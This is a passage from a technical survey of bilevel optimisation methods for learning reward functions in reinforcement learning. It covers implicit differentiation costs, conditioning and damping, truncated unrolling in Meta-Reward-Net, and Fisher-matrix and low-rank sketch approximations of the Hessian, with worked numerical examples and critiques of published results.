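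Measured times rise with the number of Neumann terms. *Your Hypergradient is Skewed* (2026) timed series of different lengths on one processor thread, for a small housing-data task. A hypergradient took 1.02 milliseconds with five terms, 1.86 with ten, 3.47 with twenty and 8.79 with fifty, not counting the inner training. In the comparison from *AlignedHPO*, implicit differentiation with only five Neumann terms used 3,056 MiB and took 974 milliseconds, twelve times as long as the forward-mode method. The paper attributes most of the difference to the repeated Hessian-vector products. However, the forward-mode method computes a different quantity, because it leaves out how the fully trained inner solution would respond.

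The condition number κ also affects how many reward updates the method needs. Ji, Yang and Liang (2020), in *Bilevel Optimization*, bound the total work needed to bring the squared norm of the hypergradient below ε, assuming a strongly convex inner problem and exact derivatives. With conjugate gradients, the bound is on the order of κ³/ε updates of the outer variable and κ^3.5/ε Hessian-vector products, or about √κ products per update. For Ghadimi and Wang's method, their analysis gives κ^4.5/ε products. Making κ a hundred times larger multiplies the conjugate-gradient bound on products by ten million, though these are upper bounds and real problems can be much easier.

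### When the return is nearly flat

The Hessian has a large condition number when the policy is almost certain about some choices and undecided about others. In the worked example, near-certainty brings the Hessian close to zero. At τ = 0.1 and ν = 1, the inner optimum is θ* = 10, where the policy picks B with probability 0.000045 and the Hessian is about −4.5 × 10⁻⁶, compared with −0.0525 at τ = 0.5.

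A problem with one weight always has a condition number of 1, so suppose the policy also makes a second, independent choice between two options of equal reward, with its own weight. That weight is zero at the optimum, and the curvature there is τ/4, or 0.025 at τ = 0.1. Dividing this by the first weight's curvature, 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, gives a condition number κ of about 5,500 for the two-weight problem. At τ = 0.5, κ is only 2.4. As τ falls, κ grows roughly like e^(1/τ), so a temperature low enough to make the policy nearly deterministic can easily make the linear system hard to solve.

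Conjugate gradients would still solve this tiny system in two steps, because H has only two eigenvalues, but the Neumann series would need about 25,000 terms. Stopping the series early can make the hypergradient far too small. With η = 4, five terms at τ = 0.1 give 0.0003, whereas the correct value is 3.0.

Numerical errors add to the problem. Prakash and colleagues used conjugate gradients to compute inverse-Hessian products for 100 small neural networks. The average error was consistently outside the interquartile range, which suggests that a few errors were very large. They also report that even regularised Hessians were poorly conditioned in their own application, an actor-critic method whose inner problem trains the critic. They criticise PARL for relying on conjugate gradients, but in the PARL paper Chakraborty and colleagues mention only software libraries and first-order approximations.

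Preconditioning can help by rescaling the system before solving it, ideally so that all the eigenvalues are about the same size. In the two-weight example, dividing each equation by its own curvature gives κ = 1. For a large network, the program would first have to find a good rescaling, which Prakash and colleagues call an art.

A simpler remedy is damping, which adds a small number μ to every eigenvalue of H. No eigenvalue can then be smaller than μ, so the condition number stays below a known limit. Damping also handles flat directions, but it changes the hypergradient wherever the true curvature is not much larger than μ. In the low-temperature example, a damping of 0.001 is 220 times the curvature and reduces the hypergradient from 3.0 to 0.014. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) shrinks the damping during training so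 that this distortion disappears. The number of conjugate-gradient steps per round must then grow in proportion to 1/√μ, up to logarithmic factors.

Sevriukov and colleagues found the same trade-off when they solved a damped system with a Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. Their final outer loss was 185 with a damping of 1, 533 with 0.001 and 699 with 100. The loss didn't vary smoothly between these values, and some settings gave very different results from run to run, so it would be hard to choose the damping without trying several values.

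### Estimating curvature from trajectories

The bounds so far assume that the program can compute exact Hessian-vector products. In supervised learning it could, at least in principle, by going through the whole dataset, but in reinforcement learning it has only sampled trajectories. Zeng and colleagues consider second-order information prohibitively expensive to estimate from samples when the environment's transition probabilities are unknown.

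Long trajectories make the estimates noisier. If every step of an n-step trajectory earns about the same reward and the scores of different steps are independent, the total reward R grows in proportion to n and the total score S in proportion to √n. A sample of the gradient is R times S, so its variance grows like n³. A sample of the Hessian contains R times SSᵀ, so its variance grows like n⁴. Doubling the trajectory length therefore multiplies the gradient's variance by 8 and the Hessian's by 16. Subtracting a baseline from the return lowers both variances, but the Hessian's still grows faster by a factor of n.

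Even with a single step, the sample can easily miss rare choices that strongly affect the estimate. At τ = 0.1, the two-option policy picks B about once in 22,000 samples. When the return includes the entropy bonus, each A in the sample contributes about −0.00004 to the estimated Hessian and each B about +0.8. The true value is the expected average of these contributions, only −0.0000045, because the rare large ones almost cancel the frequent small ones.

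Suppose a program estimates the Hessian from 1,000 samples. About 96% of the time, the batch contains no B. The estimated curvature is then nine times too large, and the hypergradient comes out as 0.33 instead of 3.0. In most of the remaining batches, B appears once. The Hessian then has the wrong sign, and the hypergradient, at about −0.02, would push the reward in the wrong direction. Estimating the Hessian with a standard error of 10% would take about 140 million samples, or about 9 million with a well-chosen baseline.

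But the optimum is simply θ* = ν/τ, so the derivative that all this work estimates, dθ*/dν, is exactly 10. The formula requires separate estimates of the mixed Jacobian and the Hessian, which are both tiny because B is rare, even though the probability of B cancels when one is divided by the other.

The Neumann series can avoid the bias that comes from inverting a noisy Hessian, because it multiplies matrices instead of inverting one. If each factor in a product comes from its own independent batch, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The remaining bias comes from truncating the series. Ghadimi and Wang's sampled version has this truncation bias and a bounded variance.

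Ji and colleagues' stochastic algorithm, stocBiO, uses independent batches and varies their sizes to save samples. The first multiplication affects every later vector in the series, so its batch is the largest, and the sizes then fall exponentially. Their bound for this noisy setting is on the order of κ⁶/ε² Hessian-vector products, compared with κ^3.5/ε when the derivatives are exact. The batches in stocBiO come from data, but a reinforcement learning program would have to run the policy to get them. With 1,000 new trajectories in every batch, the 460 terms for κ = 100 would take 460,000 trajectories for a single reward update.

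### Training the policy again for every reward update

Every update of ν changes the inner problem, so the program has to train the policy again before it can use the formula. A reward model may need hundreds of these updates. Methods that avoid the Hessian can still require this retraining. Zeng and colleagues point out that existing penalty methods often solve the inner problem to high precision before each outer update, which makes poor use of samples.

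In theory, the number of inner training steps needed also depends on the condition number. For a strongly convex inner problem, *Accelerating Inexact HyperGradient Descent for Bilevel Optimization* (2023) quotes the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients, which multiplies the squared distance from the optimum by 1 − 1/√κ at each step. At κ = 10,000, the paper's bound guarantees that the distance falls to 1% of its starting value after about 1,800 steps. Policy training has no such guarantee, because the return isn't concave.

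Starting each round from the previous policy saves much of this work, since a small change in the reward usually moves the optimum only a little. Without this warm start, Ghadimi and Wang's analysis requires an increasing number of inner steps per round. Ji and colleagues carry over both the inner solution and the vector v from the previous round, and prove that a fixed number of inner steps per round is then enough, though that number still grows with κ.

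The low-temperature example shows how long inner training can take even with exact gradients. Starting from θ = 0 with steps of size 4, gradient ascent needs about 12,000 steps to reach θ = 9. The policy then picks A 99.99% of the time, which makes its behavior almost indistinguishable from that of the optimal policy at θ = 10. Yet the formula gives a hypergradient of 1.5, half the correct value. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 220,000 steps, compared with about 20 at τ = 0.5. So even when the return has stopped improving, inner training may not have run long enough for the formula to be accurate.

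In *From Data to Rewards*, Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025) show the method working on a small problem. They learn a reward such that a model trained on it by policy gradient assigns a high likelihood to a given dataset. They use the TorchOpt library and solve the linear system with conjugate gradients. On synthetic data, they ran 100 reward updates with 50 inner steps each, or 5,000 inner steps in total, and the reward parameter ended close to the value they had derived mathematically. But the reward had only one adjustable weight, so the mixed Jacobian was a single vector. They also report neither the time nor the memory that the calculation took.

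## Meta-Reward-Net: differentiating through a few training steps

Unrolling backpropagates through a finite number of policy training steps, treating each step like a layer of a network, so the policy doesn't have to be trained to its optimum before every reward update. *Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) backpropagates through a single step, the version that requires the least computation.

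### Backpropagating through training

Suppose inner training takes K steps of gradient ascent with step size η:

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + η ∇_θ J(ν, θ_k).

If the starting point θ_0 does not depend on ν, its derivative is zero. Differentiating each step with the chain rule then gives a recursion, which Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, state for a general inner optimiser:

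dθ_{k+1}/dν = (dθ_k/dν)(I + η ∇²_θθ J) + η ∇²_νθ J.

Both second-derivative matrices are evaluated at θ_k, and I is the identity matrix. The last term is the reward's effect on the current step, while the bracketed factor carries forward its effect on earlier steps. After K steps, dθ_K/dν replaces ∇θ* in the hypergradient. This requires no matrix inversion, but the recursion still contains K mixed Jacobians and K − 1 Hessians.

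Backpropagation avoids building these matrices. It starts with a = ∇_θ f at the final weights and works backwards through the training steps. At each step, it adds η(∇²_νθ J)a to the gradient for ν, then adds η(∇²_θθ J)a to a. The second update takes one Hessian-vector product.

The backward pass uses the weights from every training step in reverse order, so memory grows with K × d_θ. For a policy with a billion weights, 50 steps take 200 GB, not counting the records inside each step. Checkpointing stores the weights only every √K steps and recomputes the rest. This reduces memory to about √K × d_θ but doubles the time. Running the recursion forwards requires no stored steps, but the program must carry the full d_ν by d_θ matrix and takes d_ν times as long.

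Truncated backpropagation runs all the training steps but differentiates through only the last few. If it differentiates through only the last step, the gradient contains no Hessian, because the weights before that step count as constants.

### A trial update of the Q-function

Meta-Reward-Net builds on soft actor-critic. Its inner level updates the policy and the critic, here called the Q-function, which has weights w. The Q-function learns by minimising

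J_Q(ν, w) = E[(Q_w(s, a) − r_ν(s, a) − γV(s′))²],

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. The average runs over stored transitions, so differentiating an update doesn't require the score terms that complicate policy gradients.

The outer loss is the usual cross-entropy on human choices, but with Q-values in place of reward totals. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 is σ(Q₁ − Q₂), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the Q-values of each segment's first state and action. Liu and colleagues justify this by equating the Q-value with the segment's expected return, but the Q-function estimates the return up to the end of the episode under the current policy, whereas the person judged only the segment. If two segments begin with the same state and action, the prediction is 50%, whatever follows. Liu and colleagues list a related limitation, that their method cannot distinguish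 good from bad actions within one trajectory.

This loss depends on ν only through w, so it has no direct term. A reward update works as follows:

1. Copy the Q-function and train the copy for one step of size α under the current reward, ŵ = w − α∇_w J_Q(ν, w).
2. Compute the preference loss L of the copy on the labelled segments, backpropagate through the step to ν, and update the reward.
3. Recompute the rewards for the same batch, then update the real Q-function and the policy.

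The gradient that reaches the reward network is

dL/dν = 2α E[(∇_w L(ŵ) · ∇_w Q_w(s, a)) ∇_ν r_ν(s, a)].

The reward enters the gradient of the squared error linearly, so the mixed Jacobian is a product of two ordinary gradients, one of the Q-value and one of the reward. The dot product of the Q-value gradient and the preference-loss gradient is a single number for each state and action. If a higher Q-value there would increase the preference loss, this number is positive and gradient descent lowers the reward for that state and action.

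The derivative leaves out the policy's response to a reward change and therefore the change in future trajectories, which PARL was designed to include. It also holds V(s′) fixed. In Q-learning, a reward affects the values of earlier states through repeated updates, so differentiating through a single step misses this effect.

Liu and colleagues add the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the reward model's own predictions and argue that training needs both losses. They also prove that the squared gradient of the outer loss falls at a rate of 1/√T over T iterations. But their theorem sets α to c₁/T for a constant c₁, and the gradient contains α as a factor. If the gradients of the Q-function are bounded, the squared gradient falls as 1/T² whatever the reward is. The theorem is therefore little evidence that the method finds a good reward.

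### Results with few preference labels

The experiments covered nine simulated robot tasks, with a scripted teacher that always preferred the segment with the higher true return. Liu and colleagues chose a different number of labels for each task:

| Tasks | Preference labels |
|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah, Button Press, Window Open | 100 |
| Quadruped | 700 |
| Door Open, Drawer Open | 1,000 |
| Sweep Into | 4,000 |
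| Hammer | 10,000 |

Liu and colleagues compared Meta-Reward-Net with PEBBLE, SURF and a version of Christiano and colleagues' method that trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They used soft actor-critic with the true reward as an upper reference. They report that, over ten runs per task, Meta-Reward-Net beat the preference-based baselines by a large margin but did not reach the upper reference. The PPO baseline failed on most of the manipulation tasks.

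The comparison with PEBBLE is the most informative, because Meta-Reward-Net is PEBBLE with the bilevel update added. Liu and colleagues varied the number of labels from 100 to 2,000 on Walker and Door Open, and the methods' results drew closer together as labels increased, so the extra gradient seems to help mainly when labels are scarce. They attribute the benefit to a more accurate Q-function, but the evidence for this is weak. The mean squared error was 0.48 ± 0.06 on Door Open, against 0.52 ± 0.05 for PEBBLE, and 0.10 ± 0.02 on Walker, against 0.12 ± 0.04.

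These results describe the state of the field in 2022. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists several later methods, including QPA, which collects comparisons relevant to the current policy, and RIME, which filters out unreliable labels. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses Meta-Reward-Net as a base method and adds the learned reward to a prior one. This improves on Meta-Reward-Net with 1,000 labels on Door Open and 100 on Button Press.

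### Truncation bias in the worked example

In the two-option problem, suppose ν = 1 and τ = 0.5 as before, and training starts at θ = 0. One step of size 1 brings the policy to θ = 0.25, where it picks A 56% of the time. The derivative of this step with respect to ν is 0.25 and the gradient of the loss is 0.562 − 0.7, so the estimated hypergradient is about −0.03, while the exact value is 0.36. Gradient descent using this estimate would raise ν because the policy does not yet pick A often enough, even though the fully trained policy picks it too often.

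Differentiating through more steps helps, but slowly. The table compares backpropagating through an entire run from θ = 0 with backpropagating through the last steps of a run that has already reached the optimum.

| Steps | Whole run from θ = 0 | Last steps at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

At the optimum, differentiating through one step gives an estimate with the correct sign but 19 times too small. Each additional step multiplies the error by 0.9475 (1 minus the curvature, 0.0525), so a tenfold reduction takes about 43 steps. At τ = 0.1, where the return is almost flat around the optimum, it takes about half a million. The estimates from successive numbers of steps are the partial sums of the Neumann series, as Shaban and colleagues show for any run that has converged.

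For a strongly convex inner problem with minimum curvature c, Shaban and colleagues bound the error from keeping only the last K steps by a constant times (1 − ηc)^K/(ηc). *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) points out that this bias therefore grows exponentially as K shrinks. It proposes an unbiased gradient estimate from forward-mode derivatives in random directions, which keeps memory low but adds noise.

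### When a short derivative is good enough

The estimate of −0.03 is the exact derivative for a learner that takes one step and stops. Shaban and colleagues make the inner algorithm part of the problem so that the outer variable can compensate for the imperfections of the actual training. Unrolling doesn't need a converged solution and can even tune the inner step size. When the optimum is available, they prefer the implicit formula with conjugate gradients, but away from the optimum its error is uncontrolled. In their experiments on hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, truncated backpropagation often performed about as well as full backpropagation in half the time.

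A reward fitted to a short training run may suit only that run. For the one-step learner in the example, the best reward is ν ≈ 3.4, which makes the policy pick A exactly 70% of the time after one step. A policy trained to convergence on the same reward picks A 99.9% of the time.

Meta-Reward-Net avoids the worst of this by continuing from the current Q-function instead of restarting. The same change fixes the example. If one-step reward updates alternate with real training steps, the process can settle only where the policy picks A 70% of the time and has finished training, which is the correct solution, ν ≈ 0.42. Shaban and colleagues prove more generally that, in problems without a direct term, even one-step backpropagation can reach an exact stationary point. They assume a long enough inner run and a full-rank mixed Jacobian, which requires at least as many reward weights as policy weights.

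This result can fail when there is a direct term, because truncation shrinks only the indirect term. When a person compares two options drawn from the policy, one-step backpropagation reduces the indirect term from four times the direct term to about a fifth of the direct term, so the two no longer cancel at the right reward. Shaban and colleagues prove that such interference can prevent convergence to a stationary point. The Bradley-Terry loss in Meta-Reward-Net also acts as a direct term, so the choice of α affects how much weight the Q-function's performance gets.

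Whether a short derivative describes the real learner also depends on how often the reward changes. Liu and colleagues run a bilevel update every 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. The derivative accounts for one training step, but the Q-function trains for thousands of steps before the next bilevel update.

### A reward model for unfamiliar preference data

For language models, *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) backpropagates through a much longer inner run. The goal is a reward model that works in domains with no preference labels. Each round picks a training domain, starts a policy from weights fine-tuned on that domain, trains it under the current reward, and tests whether it gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The gradient of the loss on this test updates the reward model. *Alleviating Shifted Distribution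 in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, by Dou, Liu and colleagues, is another attempt to handle shifted data.

The inner loss is −log π_θ(y|x) exp(r_ν(x, y)/β), which weights each example answer y to a prompt x by its reward. The answers come from a fixed dataset, so training doesn't require sampling from the policy. Jia's formula for the gradient unrolls all the inner steps. It multiplies each step's contribution by a factor I + η ∇²_θθ log π_θ · exp(r_ν/β) for every later step, so the method still involves second derivatives.

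Jia considered inner runs of 50 to 200 steps on Flan-T5 XXL, which has over 11 billion weights. Storing a copy of all the weights at each of 200 steps would take about 8.8 TB. Jia instead trained only the output layer and low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen network, but did not report the memory or time needed. The convergence proof assumes that −log π_θ is strongly convex in the weights, which is no more realistic for a large network than PARL's assumptions.

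Jia held out each of four product-review domains and 18 Reddit-question domains in turn. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to the human-preferred ones 67% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the best PPO baseline. The method had the highest win rate in all 18 domains. Training a policy directly on the same preference loss, without a reward model, gave a 54% win rate. This comparison supports learning a reward that transfers, but Jia did not test whether a shorter derivative would have done as well.

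### Differentiating the distribution of training runs

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) also differentiates the training procedure, but without backpropagating through it. The inner policy must satisfy a constraint, such as a limit on unsafe behaviour. The best policy may then not be unique and may not change smoothly with the reward, so implicit differentiation can fail. The paper defines the outer loss as the average loss of the policies that a fixed, randomised training algorithm returns.

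To differentiate this average, they make ν affect training only through probabilities. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1. In the two-option example with ν = 1, the program replaces each reward for A with +2 at probability 0.75 or −2 at probability 0.25. The mean is still 1, and a change in ν changes only the odds. Let Z be the complete record of a training run, including these random rewards. Once Z is fixed, so is the returned policy θ(Z), and the log-derivative identity gives

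∇Φ(ν) = E[∇_ν f(ν, θ(Z)) + (f(ν, θ(Z)) − b) S(Z)].

Here Φ is the average outer loss, b is a baseline that reduces the noise, and S(Z) is the sum of the derivatives of the log-probabilities of all the random rewards. Constraint signals are treated the same way. The formula contains no Hessian and no derivative of a training step.

For a learner that starts at θ = 0, samples one option and takes one step of size 1, the formula gives about −0.05. This is close to the −0.03 from unrolling and has the same sign, because both are computed for a learner that has barely started. Saxena and Aggarwal therefore also prove that their training algorithm returns a nearly optimal policy that nearly satisfies the constraint, up to a limit set by the policy network. The proof requires a Fisher matrix with no flat directions, which excludes a softmax table with a free logit for every action.

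Long runs still require many environment samples. Reaching inner accuracy δ and a squared gradient norm below ε takes on the order of δ⁻⁶ε⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors, so halving δ multiplies the bound by 64. One factor of δ⁻² is the length of a training run. Another comes from the variance of S(Z), which has a term for every random reward in the run. The third comes from using smaller reward updates, which are needed because the outer loss becomes less smooth as runs get longer.

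## Replacing the Hessian with a Fisher matrix or a low-rank sketch

Short unrolling avoids the inverse Hessian by giving up on the fully trained policy. Sevriukov and colleagues go back to the fully trained policy and the implicit formula, but swap the Hessian for a matrix that is easier to estimate. Their method, from August 2026, learns a reward from expert demonstrations. The inner problem trains a policy with an entropy bonus under the reward ν. The outer loss is the negative log-probability that this policy assigns to the expert's actions:

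f(θ) = −E_expert[Σ_h γ^h log π_θ(a_h | s_h)].

The outer data are therefore demonstrations rather than preferences, and the loss, as in reward shaping, has no direct term. The worked example's loss has this form if 70% is the share of demonstrations in which the expert picks A.

The substitute for the Hessian is the Fisher matrix,

F = E[Σ_h γ^h g_h g_hᵀ], with g_h = ∇_θ log π_θ(a_h | s_h).

The vector g_h is the score of a single step. F measures how much a small change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities, and it contains only first derivatives.

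### Why the two matrices agree at the optimum

The inner loss is −J, the regularised return with its sign changed. It is the average over trajectories of

ℓ(ξ) = Σ_h (τ log π_θ(a_h | s_h) − r_ν(s_h, a_h)).

Sevriukov and colleagues treat discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends after each step, so the sum needs no discount factor. Applying the log-derivative identity twice gives

−∇²_θθ J = τ E[SSᵀ] + E[(ℓ + τ)(SSᵀ + ∇² log p)],

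where p is the probability of the trajectory and S its score. The probabilities of all trajectories add up to 1 for every θ, so the second derivative of their sum is zero, which means E[SSᵀ + ∇² log p] = 0. If ℓ is the same for every trajectory, the factor ℓ + τ is a constant and the whole second term vanishes. In the first term, the products of scores from different steps average to zero, because the score of each step has mean zero given everything before it. What remains is

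−∇²_θθ J = τF.

In the worked example, ℓ is constant at θ* = 2, since it equals 0.5 log 0.881 − 1 = −1.063 for A and 0.5 log 0.119 = −1.063 for B. The Fisher information is σ(θ*)(1 − σ(θ*)) = 0.105. Multiplying it by τ = 0.5 gives 0.0525, the magnitude of the Hessian.

Sevriukov and colleagues guarantee a constant ℓ by assuming that the policy produces each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(R/τ) times the environment's own probabilities, where R is the total reward. This is a much stronger requirement than a rich enough class of policies, which is how they describe it. In a game with dice, the assumed distribution makes lucky rolls more likely, but no policy can influence the dice. The random ending that stands in for discounting causes the same problem, even when the environment is otherwise deterministic.

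The identity holds without this assumption, as long as the network can represent the soft-optimal policy π*. For any policy π, the shortfall in regularised return is

τ E_π[Σ_h γ^h KL(π(·|s_h) ‖ π*(·|s_h))].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At each state, it is zero when the two distributions are equal, and its second derivative at that point is that state's Fisher matrix. Changing θ also changes which states the policy visits, but this has no second-order effect because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the optimum. The Hessian is therefore τF for random environments and discounted rewards too.

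### Stopping the inner training early

Away from the optimum, ℓ varies between trajectories, so the second term of the Hessian is no longer zero and the two matrices differ. At θ = 1.8 in the worked example, the curvature is 0.0696 but τF is 0.0609. At θ = −2 they have opposite signs, because the return is convex there and a Fisher matrix never has negative eigenvalues.

A more accurate Hessian does not always give a better hypergradient, though, because the implicit formula is only valid at the optimum. At θ = 1.8, the correct value is 0.36, and the formula gives 0.28 with the true Hessian and 0.32 with τF. The Fisher matrix does better because the mixed Jacobian contains the same factor σ(1−σ), which cancels and leaves (σ(θ) − 0.7)/τ. At the low temperature τ = 0.1, the hypergradient comes within 1% of the correct value after fewer than 200 inner steps with the Fisher matrix, compared with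 about 220,000 with the true Hessian.

Such a neat cancellation isn't guaranteed in large networks, and even in this example the substitute can't correct for a barely trained policy. After one step from θ = 0, at τ = 0.5, it gives −0.28, which has the wrong sign. If the network can't represent the soft-optimal policy, the Hessian and τF can differ even after perfect training.

### From score vectors to a hypergradient

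Each round starts by training the policy under the current reward with a standard algorithm such as PPO or soft actor-critic. The program then averages the discounted scores of the expert's actions and negates the average to get ĝ, its estimate of ∇_θ f. It also runs the trained policy to collect N new trajectories and uses their score vectors to compute F̂, an estimate of the Fisher matrix.

Next it solves the damped linear system

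(τF̂ + μI) v = ĝ,

where μ is the damping. It then computes the mixed-derivative product as described earlier, using a running total of the numbers g_h · v along each trajectory as the weights b_h for the rewards. The program clips the resulting hypergradient before updating the reward.

In the worked example without damping, v is 0.181/0.0525, or about 3.44. The weight for A is 0.119 × 3.44 = 0.41. Only A's reward depends on ν, and the policy picks A 88% of the time, so the hypergradient is 0.881 × 0.41, or 0.36 again.

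This calculation needs no second derivatives, and its curvature estimate is less noisy. F contains no rewards and no products of terms from different steps, so under the earlier assumptions about an n-step trajectory, the variance of its estimate grows like n, compared with n⁴ for the Hessian.

Rare actions remain a problem. At τ = 0.1, most batches of 1,000 samples contain no B, so the curvature estimate is just the square of A's score. That score is only 0.000045, which makes the estimate about 22,000 times too small. Without damping, the hypergradient is then 66,000 instead of 3.0. A damping of 0.001 prevents this but, as before, makes the hypergradient far too small. If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the program can instead average over all of them in each state it visits, weighting each by its known probability under the policy. In this example, that gives the exact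 Fisher information.

### A sketch that fits in memory

The dense Fisher matrix has d_θ² entries, as many as the Hessian. Sevriukov and colleagues avoid storing it with Spectral Compensation Frequent Directions, a 2020 technique that summarises a long stream of vectors in a small matrix called a sketch. The program scales each score vector by √(τγ^h/N), so that the outer products of the scaled vectors add up to τF̂. It then processes them as they arrive:

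1. Put each new vector into a buffer with room for m rows.
2. When the buffer is full, stack it on the m rows of the sketch and compute a singular value decomposition, which rewrites the 2m rows as perpendicular directions ordered by strength.
3. Keep the m strongest directions, reduce their squared strengths by an amount set at the cut-off, and add that amount to the damping.

Storage falls from d_θ² to about m × d_θ numbers. An algebraic identity for matrices of this form lets the program solve the linear system by inverting a matrix with at most 2m rows.

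The sketch needs much less memory than a dense matrix, but more than conjugate gradients. For a policy with a billion weights and m = 64, the sketch takes 256 GB and a full buffer takes another 256 GB, while conjugate gradients store about 16 GB of vectors. The sketch also needs a separate gradient for every action in the sample. For a language model, that means one gradient for every token, the short pieces of text it generates one at a time.

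### Results on CartPole and LQR

Sevriukov and colleagues tested the method on two small control tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. LQR, the linear-quadratic regulator, is a classical problem with continuous actions, linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

They first varied the damping with a dense Fisher matrix:

| Damping μ | Final outer loss |
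|---|---|
| 0.001 | 533 ± 145 |
| 0.01 | 206 ± 35 |
| 0.1 | 428 ± 166 |
| 1 | 185 ± 4 |
| 10 | 502 ± 410 |
| 100 | 699 ± 227 |

The table shows good results at 0.01 and 1, with a much worse result between them. The trade-off between good conditioning and accurate curvature would instead produce a single good range in the middle. Some of the pattern may be chance, since the spreads are so wide.

In a comparison at a damping of 0.001, a sketch with m = 64 ended with an outer loss of 181.7 ± 2.6, while the dense solver ended with 219.2 ± 13.8. The sketch also ran 1.17 times as fast. The other sketch sizes, from 32 to 256, ended between 188 and 205. One likely reason the sketch beat the matrix it approximates is that it adds the strength it removes to the damping, so its real damping is higher than 0.001. The dense solver at its best damping reached 185, almost the same as the sketch. The baseline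 is also uncertain, because the dense solver had a loss of 533 in the damping test at what appears to be the same setting.

The speed advantage is doubtful as well. In a separate timing on LQR, each round took 1,171 ± 188 seconds with the sketch at m = 64 and 1,038 ± 121 with the dense solver, so the sketch was 0.89 times as fast. It reduced peak memory from 930 ± 198 MB to 711 ± 102 MB, a factor of 1.31 and the largest gain in any test. On CartPole, the sketch ran 1.29 times as fast and saved no memory, but Sevriukov and colleagues timed the dense solver only once. If the dense matrix was in main memory, the LQR policy had at most about 15,000 weights, so we can't tell from these tests how the method performs on large networks.

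The main comparison is with ML-IRL, a maximum-likelihood method published in 2022 by Siliang Zeng, Chenliang Li, Alfredo Garcia and Mingyi Hong. ML-IRL runs in a single loop, alternating one policy step with one reward update, and its reward gradient contains no Hessian. Sevriukov and colleagues gave each method 24 hours to learn a reward, then trained a new policy on that reward from scratch. They measured how well this policy predicted the expert's actions, how much true reward it earned, and how closely the learned reward's ranking of trajectories matched the true reward's ranking.

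| Task and method | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | True return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, ML-IRL | 331.2 ± 0.2 | 500 | 0.892 ± 0.009 |
| CartPole, dense Fisher | 281.5 ± 0.2 | 500 | 0.901 ± 0.007 |
| CartPole, sketch | 183.4 ± 1.7 | 500 | 0.870 ± 0.011 |
| LQR, ML-IRL | 248.3 ± 2.3 | −25.4 ± 1.3 | 0.908 ± 0.012 |
| LQR, dense Fisher | 284.6 ± 3.2 | −36.8 ± 1.8 | 0.953 ± 0.007 |
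| LQR, sketch | 252.4 ± 1.3 | −28.6 ± 1.3 | 0.972 ± 0.005 |

On CartPole, every method matched the expert's return, so the task is too easy for return to distinguish them. The sketch predicted the expert's actions best there but ranked trajectories worst. On LQR, where the expert earned −23.2 and a random policy about −10,800, ML-IRL had the best return and likelihood, and the sketch ranked trajectories best.

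ML-IRL takes 54 seconds per round on LQR, so it can make about 1,600 reward updates in 24 hours, while the Fisher methods make fewer than 90. Sevriukov and colleagues point out that the sketch matched ML-IRL with far fewer updates, which would matter if each reward update took a lot of computation. But most of the time probably goes into inner training, which neither the Fisher matrix nor the sketch speeds up.

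The Fisher identity concerns only the inner problem, so it would also hold with preference data. A preference loss would change ĝ and might add a direct term. If the comparisons came from the current policy, as in PARL, ĝ would include the noisy data-shift average. Sevriukov and colleagues did not test this.

### Supervised inner models

This use of a Fisher matrix comes from *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The inner model in that paper is trained by maximum likelihood on data from a fixed distribution. If the model reproduces that distribution exactly, the Hessian at the optimum equals the Fisher matrix, with no temperature factor. Sevriukov and colleagues had to prove a new version of this result because a policy generates its own data.

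Kong and colleagues also update the inverse during inner training instead of afterwards. Each training gradient adds one outer product to the Fisher estimate, so the Sherman-Morrison formula can update the inverse using on the order of d_θ² operations instead of d_θ³. A second processor can do this while the first continues training. Storing the full inverse still requires d_θ² numbers, so Kong and colleagues suggest K-FAC for large networks, which approximates the Fisher matrix layer by layer.

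Kong and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex inner loss, the error in the inverse after T inner steps is on the order of 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes the trained model matches the same data distribution for every value of the outer variable. Taken literally, this assumption would leave nothing to optimise when the outer loss depends only on the model's predictions, though they say the analysis extends to an approximate match. Their code also departs from the theory by using a moving average that gives old gradients less and less weight. In one experiment, on a classifier with 7,850 parameters, the last ten gradients carry 89% of the weight in this average, so the estimate is far from a full Fisher matrix.

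In that experiment, the researchers corrupted the labels on half of 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and the outer problem was to find which labels were wrong. Natural Hypergradient Descent reached a test accuracy of 91.80%, just ahead of 91.72% for the best alternative. But its outer loss, which it was minimising, was higher than that of every other method except stocBiO, so its small lead in accuracy is weak evidence for a better hypergradient. On a task that compresses a dataset of clothing images, it came first with 5 synthetic images per class but fell behind several alternatives with 100. It was most useful on a heat-equation problem, where the inner model was a network of about 12,800 weights. There it reached a comparable final loss three to four times faster than an earlier quasi-Newton method.

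### A low-rank Hessian for the critic

Bilevel Policy Optimization (BLPO), a method from Prakash and colleagues, approximates the Hessian from a few of its columns. The critic is the inner model, and the actor, or policy, is the outer model. Both train on the true reward, so BLPO does no reward learning. Its hypergradient accounts for how the critic will respond to a change in the policy.

The Nyström method picks q columns of the Hessian at random, each of which takes one Hessian-vector product to compute. If C contains these columns and W is the q by q block where they meet the matching rows, the approximation is

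H ≈ C W⁺ Cᵀ,

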